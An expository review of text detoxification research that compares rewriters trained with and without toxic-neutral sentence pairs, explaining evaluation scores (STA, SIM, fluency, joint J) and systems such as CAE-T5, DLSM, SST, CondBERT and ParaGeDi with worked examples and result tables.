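# Rewriting toxic text with and without parallel training data: how large the gap is, and in which languages

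## The rewriting task, the kinds of training data and the scores

Text detoxification automatically rewrites a toxic sentence so that it is no longer toxic, keeps its meaning and reads naturally. An acceptable rewrite of "so why would anyone believe this moron?" is "so why would anyone believe this person?" For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) took the first sentence from a set of online comments and paid a crowd worker to write the second. A website could suggest such a rewrite to a user who is about to post, so that the remark stays in the conversation instead of being blocked.

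Some rewriters learn from thousands of toxic sentences paired with neutral versions, while others learn from unpaired text. Pairs cost money and most languages have few or none, so it matters how much worse a rewriter performs without them. The size of that gap depends a good deal on what counts as training without pairs and on how one scores the output.

"Detoxification" can also mean stopping a chatbot or other language model from generating toxic text. In that task, the output does not have to keep the meaning of an input, as Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) connects the two problems by proposing to rewrite a model's training text to remove toxicity.

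Researchers usually treat the rewriting task as a case of text style transfer: change the style, keep the content. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, give a formal version for a competition in nine languages. A system maps a toxic text x to an output y, and y has to meet three conditions together:

- σ(y) = non-toxic, where σ is a style classifier;
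- δ(x, y) ≥ t₁, where δ measures how similar the two contents are;
- ψ(y) ≥ t₂, where ψ estimates fluency.

The thresholds t₁ and t₂ are adjustable. The organisers used "toxic" in a narrow sense: their samples contain vulgar or profane wording, but they meant to leave out hateful messages that directly insult a person or group. Logacheva and colleagues similarly gave their crowd workers a button for "I can't rewrite the text", since some sentences are offensive because of what they claim, and rewording them won't help. So the experiments mostly concern messages that would be acceptable if worded less rudely.

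### Pairs and unpaired text

Parallel data, or pairs, are toxic sentences each aligned with a neutral rewrite of the same content. With pairs in hand, the task looks like translation, and the usual tool is a seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) model such as BART or T5. Its encoder turns the input into vectors and its decoder generates the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

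L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the toxic sentence and y the human rewrite. Every token of y counts in this sum, including the many that y shares with x. Logacheva and colleagues' workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, so a model trained on their pairs gets a great deal of practice in leaving things alone.

Unpaired data are separate collections of toxic and neutral sentences, so they have no y. They are easy to get because people have already labelled large bodies of text for toxicity. Dale and colleagues, for example, gathered 154,771 toxic sentences and as many neutral ones from comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had released for a classification contest. Such a collection shows what each style looks like but contains no example of a sentence rewritten from one style into the other, so the loss above has no target.

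A masked language model is one way around this. BERT, the best-known example, was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. If a program hides the rude word in a sentence, BERT can suggest substitutes without having been trained on any rewrites.

Sentence pairs already exist for a few styles. The Bible has translations from different epochs, and Wikipedia's edit history contains biased sentences next to their corrected versions. But people do not normally publish an insult and a polite version of the same remark, so somebody has to write the polite version. Logacheva and colleagues gave each of 21,000 toxic sentences to three crowd workers to rewrite, then had other workers check whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still offensive. This produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences and cost $811.55.

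Parallel training data remained scarce in most languages. When Dementieva and colleagues prepared their nine-language competition, only English and Russian had training sets of several thousand pairs. The other seven languages got 1,000 pairs each, split between development and testing, and in five of them a few hired native speakers wrote the non-toxic versions. The work is still manual in 2026. For Tatar, *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes two native speakers rewriting the sentences and a moderator reviewing them.

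### What "without parallel data" covers

A developer who lacks pairs in the target language may still have quite a lot to work with. In rough order of how much help there is:

1. **A word list only.** A program looks up each word and removes the ones on the list. Nothing learns anything.
2. **Unpaired text with toxicity labels.** The labels can train a classifier, a language model of each style, or a seq2seq model that restores corrupted sentences.
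3. **Unpaired text with a reward.** The model produces rewrites, something scores them, and training favours what scored well. *Learning from Response not Preference* (2024) works close to this, training a rewriter on non-parallel data with the response of a toxicity screener.
4. **Pairs in another language.** English pairs train the rewriter, and translation or a multilingual model carries the skill across.
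5. **Synthetic pairs.** A machine writes or translates the neutral side, or both sides. In *SynthDetoxM* (2025) large language models do the annotators' job. Logacheva and colleagues tried an older route and searched ParaNMT, a huge corpus of machine-translated English paraphrases, for toxic-neutral pairs. Workers approved 1,393 of the 6,000 candidates they saw.
6. **A prompted general model.** A developer gives a large language model an instruction and perhaps a few example rewrites, with no further training.

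"Unsupervised" here means that a method uses no toxic-neutral pairs in any language. Such a method can use word lists, labelled unpaired text or rewards, but not cross-lingual transfer or synthetic pairs. A prompted model counts as unsupervised only if its prompt contains an instruction and no example pairs. This distinction is slightly unreliable because outsiders can seldom tell whether the model was originally trained on published pairs.

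This definition is stricter than the one some papers use. Dementieva and colleagues call their Backtranslation baseline unsupervised, but it translates a sentence into English and rewrites it there with a BART model trained on the English ParaDetox pairs. It needs no Ukrainian or Hindi pairs to work in those languages, but it depends on thousands of human rewrites in English, so it is not unsupervised by this definition. Dale and colleagues built one of their systems on a general paraphraser trained on part of ParaNMT. That corpus contains some toxic-neutral pairs, and the training data probably included a few, but the system counts as unsupervised because nobody selected them to teach detoxification.

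### Three scores

A toxic sentence has many good rewrites, so matching one reference word for word is a weak test. Researchers instead score the three required properties separately, each from 0 to 1.

Style transfer accuracy (STA) measures non-toxicity, commonly as the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic. The classifier makes mistakes. Dale and colleagues trained two classifiers, one to help their system and one to grade it, and both reached an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.76 on the Jigsaw test set.

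SIM (similarity) measures how well a rewrite preserves meaning. An encoder turns the input and the output into vectors u and v, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). An exact copy scores 1, but a higher SIM doesn't always mean a better rewrite, because removing an insult also changes the vector. The human rewrites in Logacheva and colleagues' test set averaged 0.77.

Studies differ most in how they measure fluency (FL). Logacheva and colleagues used a classifier trained on CoLA, a corpus of English sentences with judgments of grammatical acceptability. Few languages have such a corpus. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, and required the output to be no less fluent than the input. Dementieva and colleagues used ChrF1, which counts the character sequences that an output shares with the human rewrite.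 This measures similarity to the human rewrite rather than fluency directly, and *SynthDetoxM* calls it a coarse approximation of fluency.

### Two ways to get one number

Researchers rank systems by a joint score, J, which they get by multiplying the individual scores. A polite, fluent sentence about something else gets a J of 0, whereas a sum could still rate it highly. *AMEND* (2026), for example, ranks its candidate rewrites by a weighted sum, with weights of 0.55 for non-toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency. The same sentence would earn 0.70 under those weights, so *AMEND* has to discard candidates with low similarity or fluency before it applies the sum.

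There are two ways to multiply, however. One can average each score over the n test sentences and multiply the averages:

J = mean(STA) × mean(SIM) × mean(FL)

Or one can multiply within each sentence and average afterwards, as the organisers of the PAN competitions do:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

Take two systems and two test sentences, with invented numbers:

| | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
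|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, sentence 1 (copies the input) | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| System A, sentence 2 (changes the subject) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **System A, average** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | **0.10** |
| System B, sentence 1 (good rewrite) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| System B, sentence 2 (garbled and still toxic) | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **System B, average** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | **0.45** |

Multiplying the averages gives both systems 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30. Multiplying the scores for each sentence and then averaging gives 0.10 for A and 0.45 for B. Only the per-sentence formula reflects that system B handled one of its two sentences properly and system A handled neither. With fluency constant at 1, the gap between the formulas is exactly the covariance of STA and SIM, which is −0.20 for A, whose outputs are clean when they are off the subject, and +0.15 for B.

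The problem also occurs in real evaluations. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a deliberately useless system for making informal English formal. It copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random formal sentence. The product of its average scores was 0.20, the same as for a real neural system from the year before. The per-sentence J was 0.07 for the useless system and 0.20 for the real one. They proposed the per-sentence formula for this reason, and Dale and colleagues adopted it for detoxification.

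The formula behind the *ParaDetox* results is less clear. Logacheva and colleagues describe J as "the multiplication of the three individual metrics", which suggests that they multiplied the averages, and most of their published values fit that reading. But one system with averages of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.30, has a listed J of 0.25, and rounding cannot explain the difference. They probably multiplied the three scores for each sentence and then averaged the products. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, a companion paper on Russian, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) say explicitly that they did this.

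### Copying and deleting

Nearly every comparison includes two systems that need no training. One of them, the Duplicate baseline, returns the toxic input unchanged, so a system that scores below it does worse than leaving the text alone. Duplicate's SIM is 1 by definition and its fluency is that of the original text, but its STA is close to zero. On the English *ParaDetox* test set, it scored 0.02 for STA, 1.0 for SIM and 0.91 for fluency, which gave a J of 0.02.

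Deleting the whole text fails in the opposite way, because an empty output contains no insult but also no meaning. The Delete baseline removes only the words on a toxic list, so most of the content survives and SIM stays high (0.93 on the same test set), but fluency is only 0.64. Removing a rude word that the sentence depends on leaves the sentence incomplete: "your types of examples are idiotic" becomes "your types of examples are." Delete also misses any insult made of ordinary words, and its quality is limited by its list. The lists that Dementieva and colleagues compiled range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian, partly because Russian words take so many forms. Because the lists differ so much, Delete is hardly the same baseline in any two languages.

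### Why J does not travel between studies

Even where two studies print the same three abbreviations, the quantities behind them differ.

| Study | What SIM compares | What FL measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logacheva and colleagues, English | output with input | acceptability, by a CoLA classifier |
| *MultiParaDetox* | output with input | perplexity, relative to the input |
| Dementieva and colleagues, PAN 2024 | output with input | ChrF1 overlap with a human rewrite |
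| PAN 2025 | output with input (weight 0.4) and with a human rewrite (0.6) | xCOMET, a learned metric that uses the input and a human rewrite |

The last row follows *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which adds that the 2025 version of STA penalises outputs more toxic than the human rewrite. Replacing a CoLA classifier with ChrF1 can change J substantially even when the outputs stay the same, because a grammatical rewrite then loses points if its words differ from the reference. *MultiParaDetox* also defines each component as 0 or 1. Taken literally, this makes J the share of sentences that pass all three tests rather than an average of products of graded scores.

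Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers share a test set. *DiffuDetox* (2023) used the same 671 English test sentences as Logacheva and colleagues and computed J from the same kinds of component. But it generated 20 candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest J, so it chose its outputs using the same score that it reported. A J of 0.6 in one paper and 0.5 in another is therefore very weak evidence that the first system rewrites better. Differences within one study, on one test set with one scorer, are stronger evidence, though even there automatic scores often correlate poorly with human judgment, as Protasov, Babakov and colleagues note in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*.

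## Learning to rewrite by denoising unpaired text

A pair-trained model has a human rewrite to aim at. Denoising does without one by making every sentence its own target: a program damages the sentence and the model learns to repair it. If the model also gets a label for the sentence's style, the same training can produce a rewriter. With an invented example:

1. Take a sentence from the neutral collection, "the mayor has no plan for the buses."
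2. Hide some words at random, which might leave "the mayor has ___ plan for the ___."
3. Feed the damaged sentence to the encoder and start the decoder's output with the label "civil:".
4. Adjust the weights so that the original sentence becomes a more probable output.
5. Do the same with toxic sentences, using the label "toxic:".
6. After training, feed in an undamaged toxic sentence with the label "civil:".

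The hope is that the model has learned to take the content from the input and the style from the label. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained a system called CAE-T5 in this way. Its denoising loss, averaged over all sentences x, is

L_DAE = −log P(x | η(x), s)

where η(x) is the damaged copy and s is the sentence's own style. The damage matters. If the encoder received x intact, the model could reach a perfect loss by copying every word and ignoring the label. With words missing, the label helps it guess what belongs in the gaps.

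But in denoising the label always matches the sentence. The model never practises the mismatch in step 6, and it could respond to it with a fluent, polite sentence about something else. A second loss, cycle consistency, is there to prevent that. The model rewrites x into the other style, s′, which gives a sentence ŷ, and then has to get x back from ŷ:

L_CC = −log P(x | ŷ, s), where ŷ is the model's rewrite of x into style s′

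If ŷ has lost the subject of x, the return trip fails and the loss is high.

Only the return trip trains the model. The model produces ŷ by choosing one word after another, and gradients (which determine how training changes each weight) can't pass through those choices, so CAE-T5 treats ŷ as fixed. When x is toxic, the return trip teaches the model to turn civil text into toxic text, the reverse of the goal. The useful training comes from neutral sentences, because the model writes a toxic version of each one and then learns to turn it back into the original. The model thus makes its own training pairs, in which a person wrote the neutral sentence and the model wrote the toxic one.

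### Reddit and Twitter, 2018

Detoxification research used a cycle loss before it used denoising. In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018) trained a small recurrent network (one that reads a sentence word by word) to reproduce undamaged sentences and, through the cycle loss, to recover them after converting them to the other style and back. A style classifier, trained alongside the network, penalised rewrites that it did not classify as the requested style. The decoder had attention, which gives it access to individual input words.

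They used an existing offensive-language classifier to sort short posts into about 224,000 offensive and 7.1 million inoffensive training sentences from Reddit, and 59,000 and 2 million from Twitter. For comparison, they trained a cross-aligned autoencoder, an earlier system designed to encode both styles in one shared representation. On Reddit, the classifier labelled 99.5% of their own model's outputs inoffensive, against 87.7% for the older system, and similarity to the input was 0.933 against 0.894. The 99.5% figure is probably too high, because the same classifier had sorted the training data. Their model's perplexity was worse, at 116 against 94.

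Much of the perplexity probably comes from the model replacing a common swearword with "big" nearly everywhere, as in "you're big pathetic." Neither the classifier nor the cycle loss does much to penalize this substitution. "Big" is inoffensive, and if it regularly stands for the same swearword, the model can easily reconstruct the original text.

The cycle loss did help, though. When Melnyk and colleagues removed it from the Twitter model, perplexity rose from 163 to 258. When they also removed attention, perplexity reached 752 and similarity fell from 0.947 to 0.876, while the share of inoffensive outputs rose to 100%. They also warned that such models work only when the offence lies in particular words.

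### CAE-T5 on news comments

Laugier and colleagues started from the large version of T5, which has about 800 million weights and had already learned fluent English from a huge amount of text. They trained it on sentences from Civil Comments, a set of two million reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites. They scored each sentence with a BERT toxicity classifier and kept the 90,293 that scored above 0.9 as toxic and the 5.65 million that scored below 0.1 as civil. The noise function picked 15% of the tokens at random, then replaced most of these with a mask symbol and one in ten with a random word.

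The denoising loss and the cycle loss each had a weight of 1.0. In preliminary runs without the cycle loss, the output kept little of the original content. With the cycle loss at twice the weight of the denoising loss, the model kept too much of the input and changed the style less often.

They also had to change T5. Its decoder normally attends to every input word, and when it did, the output barely differed from the input. So they removed this attention and passed the whole sentence through a single vector. This makes it harder to copy the input, but also to keep the details of a long comment.

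For comparison, they ran the cross-aligned autoencoder, two versions of Style Transformer (an unpaired system trained against a discriminator) and a baseline that masks the words a classifier finds toxic. They combined the automatic scores as a geometric mean, the cube root of STA × SIM ÷ perplexity. The last column below comes from crowd workers, who rated rewrites of 100 comments for civility, fluency and content on a scale of 1 to 5. A rewrite counted as a success if it scored at least 4 on all three.

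| Output | STA | SIM | Perplexity | Geometric mean | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 0.005 | – |
| Random civil comment | 1.00 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.311 | – |
| Human rewrites | 0.82 | 0.74 | 9.2 | 0.404 | – |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.38 | 11.8 | 0.313 | 6% |
| Masked toxic words | 0.87 | 0.56 | 7.5 | 0.401 | 6% |
| Style Transformer, conditional | 0.98 | 0.68 | 47.2 | 0.242 | 5% |
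| Style Transformer, multi-class | 0.99 | 0.68 | 64.0 | 0.219 | 5% |
| CAE-T5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5.2 | **0.466** | **13%** |

CAE-T5 has the best geometric mean, but that score is hard to trust. A random civil comment scores higher than both Style Transformers, and sentences with the rude words masked out score almost as high as human rewrites. CAE-T5 ranks above the human rewrites only because of its low perplexity, which was even lower than that of real civil comments. The human rewrites scored higher on both STA and SIM.

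The crowd workers' ratings are better evidence, and CAE-T5 also did best on those, scoring 2.52 out of 5 overall. No other system scored above 1.93. CAE-T5 led on fluency and content but came last on civility, at 2.72. Its success rate of 13% is low, but it's hard to say how low, because human rewrites weren't rated the same way and some of the comments may have had no acceptable rewrite.

### What went wrong in the rewrites

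Some of CAE-T5's rewrites remove the insult and keep the meaning. In "Do you think any of those idiots vote?", for example, the model replaced "those idiots" with "those people." Other rewrites change the claim, as when "Dubya was a moron," about George W. Bush, became "dubya was a republican."

Laugier and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds and measured how often two of them occurred in 100 outputs. In 34%, the model invented content, often only a few words, and in 17% it added something unnecessary after the thought was complete. Longer comments led to more invention. The researchers attributed both problems to the probabilistic nature of generation, though the single vector probably contributes a good deal to the invention. On restaurant and business reviews, where similarity was also rather low, they themselves concluded that the vector did not fully capture the meaning.

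The third kind is a reversal of the writer's opinion. The model rewrote "Stupid comment" as "interesting comment," and a crude dismissal of the flag as "i love the flag." Laugier and colleagues attributed these reversals to the data. Toxic comments tend to be negative, so a model that learns the difference between toxic and civil text also learns some of the difference between attacking and supporting.

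This problem isn't limited to one dataset. The label "civil" stands for whatever separates the two sets of sentences, including opinions and topics as well as rudeness, and nothing in either loss marks rudeness as the part to change. Dale and colleagues give an example from earlier work on rewriting men's sentences as women's, where a beard that makes someone look like a Viking turned into hair that makes them look like a Mermaid. In sentiment transfer, the usual test for these methods, the goal is to reverse the opinion, whereas a detoxifier has to preserve it.

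The cycle loss only partly protects against changes in meaning, because it measures whether the original can be recovered from the rewrite, not whether the two mean the same thing. If the model replaced "moron" with "republican" and could reliably turn it back, the loss would be low. The quality of the pairs that the model makes for itself also depends on its toxic versions. When it makes a neutral sentence toxic by changing the topic, it then learns to detoxify by changing the topic back. A human-written pair directly shows the model "moron" becoming "person" while the rest of the sentence stays the same.

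Laugier and colleagues considered collecting pairs. They asked five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences, but only 427 of the 2,500 answers were usable, because the workers either called the sentence impossible to rewrite or left it unchanged. They took this low yield as an argument for unsupervised training. Logacheva and colleagues successfully collected pairs a year later, which weakens that argument.

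### Two relatives, DLSM and SST

Two other unsupervised systems matter here because researchers later tested them against models trained on pairs. (MaRCo, a later word-replacement system, also uses denoising models.)

The Deep Latent Sequence Model, or DLSM, comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*. It treats two unpaired collections as a paired one with half of every pair missing. Behind each toxic sentence x, it assumes an unseen neutral sentence ȳ from which x arose. Adding up the probability over every possible ȳ is out of the question, so training raises a lower bound instead:

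log P(x) ≥ E_q[log P(x | ȳ)] − KL(q(ȳ | x) ‖ P(ȳ))

Here q is the rewriter, which proposes neutral sentences for x, and E_q averages over its proposals. The first term measures how well one can recover x from a proposal, so it is the cycle loss again. KL measures how far the distribution of proposals is from P(ȳ), a language model of neutral text. This term serves the same purpose as a style classifier, and it also discourages the rewriter from producing similar sentences over and over. A matching bound covers the neutral sentences. The model can't write realistic sentences at first, so He and colleagues start with plain reconstruction and phase it out, usually within three passes through the data.

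The Stable Style Transformer, or SST (Lee, 2020), deletes words from sentences in a more targeted way. It removes each word in turn and measures how much a classifier's confidence in the style drops. It then deletes the words that caused the largest drops first, until the confidence falls below a threshold or too little of the sentence is left. An encoder-decoder rebuilds the sentence from the remaining words and a style label. One loss compares the result with the original sentence when the label is the original style. For the opposite style there is no target sentence to compare with, so a second loss uses the classifier's prediction of the result's style.

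Lee developed this on product and business reviews, where both styles have telling words, such as "delicious" and "tasteless." But a neutral comment is recognizable mostly because it contains nothing rude, so when the program looks for telling words in a neutral sentence, it may find little to delete except content. That would make SST's training poor preparation for detoxification.

### How denoising compares with training on pairs

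The main English comparison, by Logacheva and colleagues, included DLSM and SST, and both scored well below the models trained on pairs. It left out CAE-T5, which matters because CAE-T5 started from the pre-trained T5 model. DLSM's encoder-decoder started from random weights, and SST is a small network with three layers each in its encoder and decoder. Some of the gap between these two models and a BART trained on pairs may therefore come from pre-training rather than from the pairs.

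There appears to be no published test of CAE-T5 against a model trained on parallel data. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, write that methods like CAE-T5 typically preserve meaning poorly, but they left it out of their experiments on the *ParaDetox* test set. *Learning from Response not Preference* cites CAE-T5 as earlier work but compares its system with DLSM, SST and others instead. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) includes word deletion and masked-word replacement among its unsupervised systems, but no denoising model.

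The closest study is on hate speech. In *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022) collected 3,027 pairs of hateful posts and rewrites that are less hateful but not necessarily harmless. They trained BART on the pairs and retrained Style Transformer and the cross-aligned autoencoder, two of the systems that CAE-T5 had outscored. BART scored 82.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences with the human rewrite from 0 to 100. Style Transformer scored 15.55 and the autoencoder 0.93.

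That is a huge gap, but the comparison was lopsided. There were only about 2,100 training examples, and Masud and colleagues blame the lack of a large corpus for the junk that most of the unsupervised systems produced. CAE-T5's toxic sentences alone numbered more than forty times that. BART was also given hand-marked hateful phrases and left the rest of each post untouched, which raises BLEU scores. The result shows how much more useful a few thousand sentences are when they come in pairs, but it is weak evidence of how well denoising works with millions.

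In a smaller experiment, however, denoising removed more toxicity than training on pairs. Mukherjee, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi*, trained mBART, a multilingual relative of BART, on just 508 English pairs. They also deleted the words that a classifier found toxic and trained mBART to rebuild the sentence. With deletion, 80.6% of outputs passed as non-toxic, against 67.4% for plain training on pairs, and similarity was practically the same. Fluency was worse, with a perplexity of 305 against 221, and one output read "and telling nato to off," the same as the result of simply deleting the toxic words. Deletion also scored better in Hindi, but the classifier used for those scores was right only 59.8% of the time. The deletion system may also have been trained on pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the target was non-toxic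 text from their dataset, which could mean the undamaged original of a neutral sentence or the human rewrite of a toxic one, in which case both systems learned from the same 508 pairs.

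## Replacing masked words and steering a paraphraser

A denoising system has to learn rewriting entirely from labelled sentences. Another approach starts with a model that can already do most of the rewriting and uses labelled sentences only to identify toxic wording. Dale and colleagues built two such systems in 2021. CondBERT uses BERT to replace individual words, while ParaGeDi steers a general paraphraser away from toxic wording.

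### CondBERT

*Mask and Infill* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system, Mask&Infill, that works much like CondBERT. It turns negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. Given "terrible scenery and poor service," it hides "terrible" and "poor," and BERT fills the gaps with positive words. It chooses which words to hide partly by comparing how often a phrase occurs in positive and negative reviews.

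Wu and colleagues trained BERT to restore hidden words with the help of a sentiment label, then switched the label to get a rewrite, as in CAE-T5. On Yelp business reviews, only 43.5% of outputs had the intended sentiment. More training, with an extra loss from a sentiment classifier, raised this to 97.3%.

Dale and colleagues ran into the same problem with toxicity: BERT often suggested toxic words even when they asked for the neutral style. They therefore controlled the choice of words from outside, and found that BERT needed no training of its own on toxic or neutral text. CondBERT works as follows:

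1. Train a logistic regression classifier to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones by the words in them. The classifier learns a weight for each word, and the normalised weight serves as that word's toxicity score.
2. Take a toxic sentence whose words score s₁ … sₙ, and mark every word that scores above t = max(0.2, max(s₁ … sₙ) / 2).
3. Get replacements for each marked word from BERT, and lower the probability of any suggestion with a positive toxicity score.
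4. Allow a replacement of several tokens. BERT adds them one at a time, and the replacement's score is the harmonic mean of their probabilities.
5. Re-rank the candidates by how similar their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) are to that of the original word.

The threshold t varies with the sentence. If the rudest word scores 0.9, t is 0.45, so a mildly rude word scoring 0.3 stays. The same word would be replaced in a sentence with no ruder word.

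Take the sentence "this stupid rule helps nobody," with invented numbers throughout. Suppose "stupid" scores 0.90 and no other word scores above 0.10. The threshold is 0.45, so the program marks only "stupid." BERT gives the two words of "badly planned" probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, whose harmonic mean is 0.08. For simplicity, the last column multiplies the other three:

| Candidate | BERT's score | Toxicity penalty | Similarity to "stupid" | Product |
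|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 0.30 | × 1 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| dumb | 0.15 | × 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| strange | 0.05 | × 1 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| badly planned | 0.08 | × 1 | 0.50 | **0.040** |

BERT alone would have chosen "new," which fits the sentence but loses the criticism, and similarity alone would have favoured "dumb." Combining the three numbers produces "this badly planned rule helps nobody."

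Dale and colleagues disabled parts of CondBERT one at a time. Removing the toxicity penalty lowered STA from 0.91 to 0.57 and J from 0.50 to 0.33. Allowing only one token per gap lowered fluency from 0.75 to 0.56 and J to 0.40. Removing the similarity ranking left J at 0.50.

Letting BERT see the original word also made little difference. CondBERT normally leaves the word visible to keep the suggestions close in meaning. When Dale and colleagues masked it instead, SIM fell from 0.73 to 0.69, STA rose to 0.94 and J stayed the same. They list the same scores for CondBERT in their main comparison, so they probably used the masking version there.

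The method is fairly easy to move to another language, since it needs only a BERT model and some labelled text. There is a Russian version, and *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* adapts it to more languages with multilingual BERT.

### ParaGeDi

ParaGeDi writes a new sentence from beginning to end. It extends GeDi, a method that Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, developed to steer the language model GPT-2, for example away from toxic text. Dale and colleagues put a T5 paraphraser in GPT-2's place, so that the output would keep the meaning of an input. At each step, the next token has the probability

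P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, c) ∝ P_LM(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) · P_D(c | y₁…yₜ)ʷ

where

- x is the toxic input, y₁…yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far and yₜ is a candidate for the next one;
- c is the desired style, here neutral;
- P_LM is the paraphraser's own probability for the candidate;
- P_D is the probability that the output, with the candidate added, is neutral;
- w sets the strength of the steering;
- ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled so that they sum to 1 over the vocabulary.

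P_D comes from a separate language model, a GPT-2 trained on sentences with a "toxic" or "polite" label in front. Given a label, this model estimates how probable a text is in that style. Bayes' rule turns the two estimates into a probability for the style:

P_D(c | y₁…yₜ) = P(c) · P_CC(y₁…yₜ | c) / Σ_c′ P(c′) · P_CC(y₁…yₜ | c′)

P_CC is the labelled language model, P(c) is the prior probability of the style, and the sum covers both styles. An ordinary classifier could also supply P_D, but it would have to process every possible next token separately, and vocabularies commonly have more than 20,000 tokens. The language model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass per label. Krause and colleagues point out that dividing by the sum also cancels what the two styles have in common, such as the typical subjects of the training text.

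Suppose the paraphraser is rewriting "this stupid rule helps nobody" and has written "this." The numbers are again invented. Both styles have the same prior, "this" is equally common in each, and w is 2:

| Next word | Paraphraser | Neutral model | Toxic model | P_D | Paraphraser × P_D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.60 | 0.0010 | 0.0190 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| bad | 0.15 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.60 | 0.0540 |
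| rule | 0.10 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.80 | **0.0640** |
| wonderful | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.0090 |

The paraphraser scored "stupid" far above the other words, but "rule" now ranks first, and the sentence can continue as "this rule helps nobody." ParaGeDi keeps the ten best partial sentences, so "this bad…" also remains a candidate for now. When the candidates are complete, ParaGeDi uses a toxicity classifier to pick the least toxic one.

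If w were 20, "wonderful" would score three times as high as "rule", because the steering would outweigh the paraphraser. Dale and colleagues guard against this with an upper bound on P_D. With a bound of 0.8, "wonderful" gets no larger a boost than "rule" and again scores lower. The bound thus discourages the model from adding polite words while still letting it avoid rude ones. Without it, STA reached 0.99, but SIM dropped from 0.66 to 0.35 and J from 0.50 to 0.27. Weak steering also gave poor results, with an STA of only 0.56 and a J of 0.38 when w was 1.

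Strictly speaking, P_D should also depend on the input x. Leaving x out is an approximation, but it makes it possible to train the style model on labelled text without pairing toxic sentences with their rewrites. The paraphraser can be trained separately on paraphrases of any kind, provided that both models use the same vocabulary.

### The 2021 comparison

Dale and colleagues compared their two systems with a range of others on the 10,000 sentences from the Jigsaw comments that their classifier rated most toxic. J here is the per-sentence version.

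| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | **0.50** |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | **0.50** |
| Mask&Infill | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| DRG-Template | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| DRG-Retrieve | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| DLSM | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 trained on 200 pairs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| STRAP | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
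| Translation into Igbo and back | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| T5 paraphraser without steering | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| SST | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

DRG-Retrieve returns a similar neutral sentence from the training data, and DRG-Template puts style words from such a sentence into the original. STRAP, by Krishna and colleagues, learns from pairs that a paraphraser generated. The table has no Delete or Duplicate baseline.

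The systems that scored 0.50 and 0.05 were both trained without toxic-neutral pairs, so a comparison of supervised and unsupervised rewriting can depend heavily on which unsupervised system is used. Part of the spread comes from pre-training, since DLSM and SST had to learn to write from scratch. But pre-training alone isn't enough for a high score, because the T5 paraphraser scored only 0.11 without steering.

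The only system trained on human-written pairs, a GPT-2 model trained on 200 pairs, matched DLSM, which was trained on about 300,000 unpaired sentences. Dale and colleagues suggested that more pairs would improve the GPT-2 model. They also tried training ParaGeDi's paraphraser on about 500,000 candidate toxic-neutral pairs mined from ParaNMT, of which only around half were valid. This raised ParaGeDi's J to 0.54, but meant the system was no longer unsupervised. BART trained on the *ParaDetox* pairs later outperformed both CondBERT and ParaGeDi, as *GPT-DETOX* (2024) notes.

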